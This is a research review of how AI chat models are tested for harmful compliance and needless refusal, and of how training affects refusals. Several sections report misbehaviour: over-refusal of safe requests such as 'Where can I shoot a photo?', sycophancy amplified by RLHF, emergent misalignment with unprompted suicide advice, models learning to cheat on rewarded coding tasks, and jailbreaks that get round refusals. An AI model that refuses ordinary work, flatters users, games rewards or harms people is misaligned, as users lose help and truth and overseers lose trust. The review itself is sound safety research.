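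Trained people are the most reliable judges, but they are slow and expensive. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) had three annotators label 3,000 answers as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 92 per cent of them. Of the five automatic filters the researchers tried on the same answers, the best was a prompt to GPT-4, which agreed with the human labels 89 per cent of the time. It caught 95 per cent of the unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the safe ones. Because there were about four times as many safe answers as unsafe ones, GPT-4's labels would have given an overall unsafe rate of about 29 per cent, compared with 20 per cent from the human labels. Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, caught only 18 per cent of the unsafe answers, and its accuracy of 72 per cent was lower than the 80 per cent that would come from labelling every answer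 safe.

Language models used as judges agree much more closely on how often chat models refuse needlessly than on how often they comply harmfully. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) had two language models from different companies judge the same answers. Across the models tested, the judges' figures for needless refusals correlated at 0.99, but their figures for harmful compliance correlated at only 0.36. On one benchmark, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11 per cent, and the other put it at ten times that. The judges disagreed mainly about answers that gave partial help or began with a warning.

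The simplest way to measure compliance is to search answers for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". This works best on older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 72 per cent of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a phrase search is more likely to miss their refusals and overstate their compliance.

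Compliance rates, even if judged perfectly, don't measure whether the answers would help someone who means harm. Vidgen and colleagues counted a few answers as not unsafe because they were too vague to help anyone. By contrast, *The Safety Divide*, a comparison of open models by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, counted answers as harmful even when they gave wrong addresses. The biology test in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy".

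A model can also comply with a request but fail at the task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, never refused in CAISI's test of writing software exploits, but it reached only about 21 per cent of the milestones on the full benchmark.

A compliance rate based on one attempt per request can understate the risk, because people can ask again. If a model complied with a request 10 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one compliant answer.

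### SimpleSafetyTests and the open models of 2023

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 short English requests that almost any chat model should decline. Vidgen and colleagues wrote 20 for each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are instructions. The researchers sent them to 11 open models and four closed ones, first without a system prompt.

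| Open model | Parameters | Unsafe answers, all requests (%) | Unsafe answers, scams and fraud (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon | 40 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Zephyr (alpha) | 7 billion | 9 | 10 |
| StableLM | 7 billion | 23 | 35 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 24 | 40 |
| Zephyr (beta) | 7 billion | 36 | 55 |
| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 37 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 49 | 65 |
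| Wizard-Mega | 13 billion | 50 | 75 |
| Open Assistant | 12 billion | 60 | 80 |
| Dolly v2 | 12 billion | 69 | 75 |

Among the closed models, Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe answers, GPT-4 gave one, and the worst, Cohere's Command, gave ten.

Meta had put Llama 2 through several rounds of harmlessness training. The developers of Zephyr, Vicuna, Mistral 7B Instruct, Open Assistant and Wizard-Mega reported none. Google had evaluated Flan-T5 for toxicity but warned developers to assess its safety before using it in an application. Falcon's developer also left it to users to add guardrails, yet Falcon gave only one unsafe answer, so a low rate of unsafe answers doesn't prove that a model had harmlessness training.

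The beta version of Zephyr gave four times as many unsafe answers as the alpha version, although both had the same base model and datasets and neither had harmlessness training. The test used only 100 requests, so the beta version's 36 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points, which is too small to explain the gap. A likely cause is that the beta version had three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback, while the alpha version had one. Ko and colleagues later found that training on UltraFeedback lowers a model's refusal rate, so more passes would probably lower it further. However, the versions may also differ in other details of training, and nobody has tested the effect of the number of passes on its own.

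Zephyr's beta version did worst on fraud, which fits the fraudulent text message in its developers' paper.

### What a system prompt can do

Vidgen and colleagues repeated the test with a system prompt that Mistral AI had published as a guardrail. The prompt's instructions were to "assist with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful or unethical content. Across all 15 models, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25 to 16 per cent.

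The effect varied widely between models. Zephyr's beta version fell from 36 per cent to 17, Wizard-Mega from 50 to 15, and Mistral 7B Instruct from about half to 10. Dolly v2 rose from 69 to 73 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

A prompt of four short sentences can stop about half of Zephyr's unsafe answers. Like Anthropic's helpful-only model, Zephyr seems able to recognise many harmful requests when told to look for them. About one request in six still got an unsafe answer with the prompt. The researchers didn't test whether the prompt made the models refuse safe requests.

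### Academic tests in 2025 and 2026

Bugaud's study covered seven subjects, including human trafficking and surveillance, with 20 scenarios in each. Every scenario had two versions, one asking the model to identify a harm and one asking it to help commit the harm. Bugaud ran five open-weight models without a system prompt and asked each one every question three times.

The average compliance rates on the harmful versions were:

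- Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters: 16 per cent
- Qwen 3, 32 billion: 40 per cent
- Gemma 3, 27 billion: 44 per cent
- DeepSeek R1, 32 billion: 51 per cent
- Mistral Nemo, 12 billion: 57 per cent

Meta and Google both report safety training for Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Qwen 3 must have learned to refuse during training, since it often declined Zhao and Dong's requests. DeepSeek reports harmlessness training for the full-size R1, but made the 32-billion-parameter version by training another company's model to imitate R1's answers. Mistral AI states that Nemo, like its 2023 model, has no moderation mechanism. The ranking roughly follows how much harmlessness training the developers describe. However, the largest model also complied least and the smallest most, and five models are too few to separate the effect of training from that of size.

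Gemma had harmlessness training, but someone who saw only its 44 per cent figure might mistake it for a helpful-only model.

Compliance varied more with the subject of the request than with the model. It averaged 15 per cent for trafficking, 22 for corruption, 50 for labour abuses, 70 for scientific fraud and 86 for surveillance. In 79 per cent of the surveillance cases, the model recognised the harm when asked to analyse the plan, then gave substantial help when asked to carry it out. Harmlessness training seems to have covered trafficking far better than surveillance.

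Some of the surveillance requests are also less clearly wrong. Employers can legally monitor staff in many places, and the models complied with 93 per cent of requests about monitoring workplaces. They still complied with 73 per cent of requests about monitoring dissent, which are much harder to defend.

Bugaud put the same scenarios to five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product. Average compliance ranged from 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6 per cent for GPT-4.1. These figures reflect Copilot's own instructions and filters as well as the models, whereas the open models ran without any such protection. Gemma 3, one of the models under test, scored the answers in both parts of the study, and no person checked its scores. A second judge, Llama 3.3, agreed with it on about 95 per cent of a sample of 140 answers.

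Al Hasan and Biswas tested a wider range of models, many of them small. They measured how often each model produced unsafe content in response to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of requests originally designed to detect over-refusal.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) | Refusals of harmless requests (%) |
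|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.79 | 0.04 |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70 | 40.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 11.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The models' rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests but still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, so a model can limit harmful compliance without refusing many harmless requests.

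Results for Mistral's small chat models vary so widely that a single figure means little. The studies used different model versions, requests and definitions. Vidgen and colleagues found unsafe answers to 49 per cent of requests for the first version. Al Hasan and Biswas found 14 per cent on OR-Bench and 2 per cent on another benchmark, but they didn't count an answer as unsafe if the model engaged with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, version 0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of the requests in a harmful benchmark.

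*Refuse without Refusal* also notes that the companies behind the official chat models it tested haven't disclosed how they trained them, so we can't tell what caused a high compliance rate. Neither Bugaud nor Al Hasan and Biswas tested Zephyr or Nous Research's Hermes models, whose developers said what they left out of training. For Hermes, the main evidence is still Nous's own RefusalBench.

### Government tests

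In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, how often GLM-5.2 complied depended on the task. The model refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, in which a model works as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. These tasks don't state a malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same work legitimately. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

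Z.ai published no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2. Its refusals suggest that the model had some harmlessness training, aimed mostly at requests that sound malicious. CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a person would run it at home. This fairly compares what users can get, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more permissive. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that it helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without objecting. It was also more capable, and CAISI scored it at 32 per cent on ExploitBench. UK AISI reported that its evaluations of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", though DeepSeek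 V4-Pro occasionally refused.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. American models responded to 8 per cent. The often-quoted 94 per cent figure shows how easily the jailbreak overcame R1-0528's refusals, but it doesn't measure how often the model complies without one.

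### The Anti-Defamation League's comparison

ADL tested 17 open models with ten prompts, most of them about antisemitism, weapons or both, and ran each prompt ten times on each model. The rate of harmful responses was 68 per cent for a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers, 44 per cent for one asking for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops, and 14 per cent for a request for Holocaust denial.

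ADL combined three rates into a "guardrail score". R is the share of answers that refuse, E the share that use evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only", and H the share with harmful content. The weights w depend on the prompt:

score = w_R × R + w_E × (1 − E) + (1 − w_R − w_E) × (1 − H)

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 out of 100 and Google's Gemma-3 scored 57, the lowest. OpenAI's closed models GPT-4o and GPT-5, included for comparison, scored 94 and 75.

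The formula rewards refusal even where another answer would be better. If w_R is 0.5 and w_E is 0.2, a model that refuses everything in one sentence scores 100, while one that never refuses but accurately corrects every antisemitic claim scores 50. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 99 largely because it refused nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of the results for that reason. GPT-5 may have lost points because OpenAI trained it to give partial, safe answers instead of refusing outright.

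ADL counted refusals and harmful content by searching for keywords, with some human review. The list of harmful words included "bomb" and "suicide", which also appear in good refusals. ADL called the study exploratory and acknowledged that this method can miss context, that it had not reported settings such as the system prompts, and that others could not fully reproduce the study.

The comparison is also weak evidence about helpful-only models, because many of the models came from companies that report doing safety training, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does show that such training can leave gaps, and that a model may answer a request for synagogue addresses even if it would refuse a more obvious threat.

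### Why a model without harmlessness training still refuses

Vidgen and colleagues found that Zephyr's beta version gave clearly unsafe answers to 36 of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests. Some of the other 64 answers may have been confused or useless, but many must have been refusals, even though nobody had deliberately taught Zephyr to refuse.

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests from the teacher model whose answers it is trained on. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that the more ChatGPT conversations open models were trained on, the less toxic their text became, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. *Lion* (2023) describes another model trained on ChatGPT's answers, without human feedback for safety, and reports that it relied on imitating ChatGPT to learn to avoid undesired behaviour.

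The results from SimpleSafetyTests fit this explanation. Vicuna and Wizard-Mega both started from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, but Wizard-Mega's developers first deleted refusals and answers containing "As an AI language model". Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 24 per cent of the requests and Wizard-Mega to 50 per cent. Wizard-Mega also trained on other datasets, so the deletions may not explain the whole gap. The two models with the highest rates, Dolly v2 and Open Assistant, trained mainly on human-written answers, so their training data contained few of ChatGPT's refusals.

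Even base models, which have had no chat training, refuse some harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Base LLMs refuse too*, 2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48 per cent on average, and the matching chat models refused 90 per cent. Both groups refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to something about the harmful ones.

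The compliance rate varies between base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 per cent of harmful prompts, and a version with supervised fine-tuning refused 99 per cent. Both studies identified refusals by their opening words, which can miss some refusals and wrongly include answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand".

ChatGPT's refusals in web training data can't be the only reason that base models refuse harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues checked this with LLaMA 1, whose web data Meta had collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while those of the two newer base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, often read like a chatbot's. Chatbot text in the training data may therefore explain how newer base models phrase their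 refusals.

As further evidence, one of the researchers found that Pythia, an older research model, refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Pythia was trained on a collection of text called the Pile. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of where chatbots' statements about themselves come from, found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. One reader of Kissane and colleagues' post suggested, more simply, that base models refuse because assistants in ordinary writing often turn down harmful instructions. A base model continuing a conversation with an assistant would then sometimes predict a refusal. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

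Chatbot phrases are rare even in newer web collections. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports 0.28 occurrences per billion tokens in Dolma, even though it includes chatbot conversations. The rate was 2,664 in a set of example answers for supervised fine-tuning and 4,907 in a set of preference data. OLMo 2's base model, trained on four trillion tokens of similar web text, rarely described itself as an AI except when continuing a story about a chatbot. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so far more often. The study measured self-description, not refusal, but its results suggest that a model learns a chatbot's manner mainly from the example answers, which in Zephyr's case would have included ChatGPT's refusals.

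Recent base models may have learned more about refusing than these collections suggest. Readers of Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to write some of the data for Qwen2. Training such a base model only on helpfulness data may therefore produce a model that refuses fairly often. Outsiders don't have Mistral 7B's training text, so they can't tell how many of Zephyr's refusals came from the base model and how many from the ChatGPT answers that remained after Hugging Face's filtering.

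## Does training for helpfulness alone change more than refusals?

Training for helpfulness alone probably changes more than refusals, but there is less evidence for this than for the effect on refusals, and much of it comes from models trained differently from Zephyr. Zephyr's developers started from a base model, so they had no earlier harmlessness training to undo. Fine-tuning a finished chat model on harmless conversations may weaken refusals that its developer trained into it. Training on deliberately bad answers has the most dramatic effects, but those answers don't help the user, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary helpfulness data.

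### Harm to the person asking

The most direct evidence comes from the helpful-only version of GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. OpenAI's researchers asked it 44 questions on topics such as health, money and political opinions, and counted 7 per cent of its answers as misaligned. An answer was misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

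In about half of the misaligned answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a personal problem. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model wasn't simply obeying its users, and any sensible judge of helpfulness would have scored these answers very low.

The researchers thought the behaviour had spread from the model's training, which rewarded it for answering every request, including those for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. Zephyr's developers did not set out to reward such answers, so the 7 per cent figure may not apply to Zephyr. The bad behaviour was also confined to a few areas.

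When the researchers fine-tuned this model further on some harmless datasets written by people, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level, mostly through the same kinds of answer. They didn't know whether this would happen with other models.

### Compassion for animals

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether helpfulness training weakens a value a model already has. They started with a version of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general question-and-answer dataset, and another on 5,000 programming examples, with the same settings. They also trained two copies by reinforcement learning, one on a different set of helpfulness prompts and one on programming.

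The ANIMA benchmark measures how well a model's answers take animals' interests into account. Another language model graded the answers, and the scores below are averages over 30 questions in English.

| Training after the compassion texts | ANIMA score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Supervised, helpfulness | 35.7 |
| Supervised, coding | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, coding | 30.3 |

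(Earlier versions of the paper gave 18.7 and 32.0 per cent for reinforcement learning. The researchers have since recalculated those scores on the same 30 questions as the others.)

In one question, a farmer asks what to do about wild horses that have overrun a property. The answer from the model with supervised helpfulness training covered culling, fencing, permits and costs, but not the horses' welfare. The coding-trained model's answer also suggested culling, but it included the ethical problems and humane alternatives. The farmer might have found either answer useful, so a judge of helpfulness would have little reason to reward concern for the horses' welfare.

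Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data interferes with compassion because both involve advice and moral judgement, while programming relies on other parts of the model. They did not examine the models' internal workings to check this.

A simpler explanation is that training on Dolly made the model worse in general. Dolly contains spelling mistakes and truncated instructions, and two of the 20 answers the researchers sampled from the Dolly-trained model were garbled. On ANIMA's control questions, which test whether a model can tell what deserves moral concern, this model scored 22 per cent, down from 56 per cent before training, while the coding-trained model scored 78 per cent. The reinforcement learning experiment counts against blaming Dolly alone, since it used different helpfulness data. But in that experiment the researchers used different reward models for helpfulness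 and coding, and the coding-trained copy also lost about half its score.

The same study's evidence on wider moral reasoning is inconsistent. On 67 English questions from a second benchmark, MORU, the coding-trained model beat the Dolly-trained one by 25.5 percentage points. When the researchers ran the benchmark in three languages, its lead on the English questions was only 2.8 points, and the two models' overall scores were almost equal. Seawell and colleagues attribute the overall near-tie mainly to poor answers in Hindi. But if the English lead had stayed at 25.5 points, the coding-trained model would have led by about 6 points overall, despite its results in Hindi and Malay.

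The study's main result makes it plausible that helpfulness training can weaken a recently taught value that users rarely ask about. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes the compassion training, the original Llama base model scored 10.2 per cent on ANIMA. If the scores are comparable, supervised helpfulness training undid about half the gain. A value that helpfulness data rewards, such as telling the truth, might survive better. The study didn't include a model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it can't show whether harmlessness data would have preserved the compassion.

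*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions on a wider range of values during training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these positions, and preference training on widely used datasets changed them little or not at all. Preference training did shift them when it used pairs of answers that the researchers had built to differ strongly in values. If Zephyr follows this pattern, it got most of its opinions from ChatGPT's answers in UltraChat, and DPO on UltraFeedback changed them little.

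### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

The clearest early evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two chat models that already had harmlessness training and fine-tuned them on Dolly and on Alpaca, another general set of instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after one pass through the data, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5.

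| Model | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 31.8 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 → 16.1 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The researchers were not trying to remove refusals in this part of the study, and they used ordinary datasets. They suggested that the models might be forgetting their earlier training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict directly with harmlessness. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was still 22.1 per cent.

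The effect on refusals depends on the training data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models, each fine-tuned three times on each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases and Dolly in 18, and each raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on narrow tasks, such as school mathematics, mostly made little difference. But a set of programming instructions weakened refusals in 15 cases, so coding data isn't always safer, despite the results on animal compassion. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the models refused harmful requests less often.

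The language of the fine-tuning data matters too. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, made 1,000 harmless examples in the style of Dolly and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on the English and translated versions. Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2 per cent of harmful requests in English before fine-tuning, 65.5 per cent after training on the English data and 76.8 per cent after training on the Hindi data. Gentler training settings reduced the last two figures to about 44 and 45 per cent.

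Other models moved in the opposite direction. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2 per cent of the harmful requests before training in Hindi and 36.5 per cent after. It also answered fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, so it may have become less capable rather than safer. The larger Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when the researchers trained and tested it in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, which a developer who tested only in English would miss.

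Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that many earlier studies chose their training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real developer would usually keep training until the model did its new task well. They fine-tuned four models this way, with five passes through each dataset, and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests after every pass.

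Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave more harmful answers on average than at the start. Both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and Qwen-3-4B was safer. Qi and colleagues reported their main results after a single pass, when the damage may have been near its worst. They also noticed that more passes did not necessarily increase harm.

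Some of the apparent damage was measurement error. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), which examines automatic judges after multilingual fine-tuning, recommends running the same judge on answers to harmless prompts and having native speakers read a sample.

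Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of requests and more on another. This weakens the claim that ordinary fine-tuning always makes a model less safe. But nonsense answers can't explain the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, because Qi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models still gave coherent and capable answers.

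Zephyr had no harmlessness training to lose, but preference training may have worn away some of the refusals it had picked up from ChatGPT.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. People who like hearing that they are right may rate agreeable answers as more helpful, so helpfulness-only training could plausibly encourage sycophancy. Direct evidence is thin, and none of the studies described here compares the sycophancy of a helpful-only chat model with that of an HH model trained the same way.

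*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the helpfulness half of Anthropic's published comparisons, of the kind used to train its helpful-only model in 2022. All else being equal, people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, and they also preferred truthful answers. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of their choices, even though Anthropic had told its workers to prefer honest answers.

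Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight preference in the data can grow during training. The formula used to derive DPO can be rearranged to give the best possible model:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Say a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction, and β is 1. Each agreeing answer then gains a factor of e, about 2.72, relative to a correction. The share of agreeing answers rises to

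0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) ≈ 0.40

If corrections score one point higher instead, the share falls to about 8 per cent. A model that never agreed with the false belief would not start to, because training would multiply a starting share of zero.

To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers also had a chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored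 higher, and less often on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a chat model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. But they did not separate helpfulness data from harmlessness data. Adding harmlessness data might not solve sycophancy, because agreeing with someone's wrong answer to a trivia question is unlikely to count as harmful.

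The effect in the data may also be uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed Anthropic's comparisons along with two other datasets. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

The best direct comparison for other kinds of honesty is still Ko and colleagues' pair of models, in which the helpful-only model was less likely to admit ignorance. Helpfulness-only training need not always have this effect, since Zephyr's preference data rewarded truthfulness and proper expressions of uncertainty.

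### Training on bad advice

Training a model on bad answers in a narrow subject can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first saw it in GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it, so the bad answers were responsible, not the narrow subject.

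The researchers also trained the helpful-only version of GPT-4o on the bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the version with harmlessness training, so harmlessness training had offered no meaningful protection. However, when they used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the other. They suggested that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it writes itself. A developer who leaves out harmlessness training may therefore have less protection against a faulty reward in later training.

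OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines how training on bad advice changes GPT-4o internally. OpenAI used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into about two million features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. After the training, features linked to malicious characters became more active, while several linked to explaining things and giving practical advice became less active. The feature whose activity fell the most usually responds strongly at the start of an assistant's reply. When OpenAI artificially strengthened this feature, misalignment fell below 1 per cent in all its misaligned models, and their answers stayed coherent.

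*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Harmful training weakened features linked to refusal, responses to people in crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Being a helpful assistant therefore seems to protect a model against general malice. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary helpfulness data causes emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's experiments, 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, though similar data may weaken refusals.

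*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice also made it less honest, lowering its score on the MASK honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The training data was deliberately harmful, so the drop shouldn't be attributed to helpfulness training.

### When the reward favours misbehaviour

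Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching a model good character first would protect it from a bad reward. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, such as being honest, avoiding harm and never cheating on a test. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests disguised in one particular way.

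The original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8 per cent of new requests in that disguise before this training and 82 per cent after 60 steps. The models with character training reached 60 per cent after 60 steps and nearly caught up with the original after 120. Continuing to reward them for following the rules on some of the other prompts kept the rate to 65 per cent. Models trained on a version of the rules without the one about harm were about as resistant, so that rule was not specifically responsible for the delay.

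The reward for these harmful answers came from a helpfulness judge, which gave higher scores to complete and compliant replies. Ordinary helpfulness data contains few harmful requests, which limits how far the result applies to Zephyr.

Character training also changed how the models reasoned. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models with character training first argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Character training did not stop the models from learning to cheat, but some of its benefits lasted. Training that rewarded harmful answers barely increased how often the models with character training lied on MASK's factual questions. After the training that rewarded cheating, they still cheated less than the original model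 on short written tasks unlike the programming ones.

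## How much harmlessness training is needed, and what does it cost?

Training a helpful-only model on a few hundred example answers can make it much less harmful when someone asks plainly for something dangerous, with almost no effect on its scores in standard ability tests. It is harder to keep the model from also refusing safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Success there seems to depend more on which harmless examples developers include than on how many refusals they include.

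### Adding a few hundred refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 of Alpaca's general instructions and answers, then trained a separate copy of a base model on each mixture. The results were similar for LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, and the figures below are for LLaMA 7B.

To make the safety examples, the researchers took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's published red-teaming data. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe answer, usually a refusal. The researchers then reviewed the answers by hand. They couldn't reuse the replies in Anthropic's data because those often failed to refuse. Anthropic had warned against training chat models on them.

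The model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. For larger comparisons, they trained another model to score the harm in an answer from 0 to 4. The scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. With 500, the average score on malicious instructions was 1.22. The paper's well-known "3 per cent" figure corresponds to about 600 examples.

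The harm scores are better for comparing models than for judging any one of them. The scoring model was trained only on red-teaming conversations, so it rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful too. The researchers corrected this by adding 2,000 harmless examples to its training data, and the safety-tuned models still scored as safer. Two of the researchers also compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and reached the same conclusion.

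The safety examples had no clear effect on ability.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The first three tests cover reading comprehension, elementary science and everyday physical reasoning. The researchers used only 300 of AlpacaEval's questions, so the differences of up to four points in its scores could easily be due to chance. None of these tests would show whether a model refuses too much, because they contain few requests that sound dangerous.

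In a separate test, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 safe questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspected that the training data had too few safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. A model that sees the word "shoot" only in requests it must decline may learn to decline safe requests that contain the word too.

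The form of the examples mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on harmful instructions. Similarly, even the model trained without safety data usually rejected a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but argued for the claim when told to.

Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests, not attempts to trick the model, and did no preference training. Ko and colleagues found that preference training on UltraFeedback lowers refusal rates, so a developer following Zephyr's procedure might lose some of the benefit during DPO unless the preference data also included safety pairs.

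### How testers measure over-refusal

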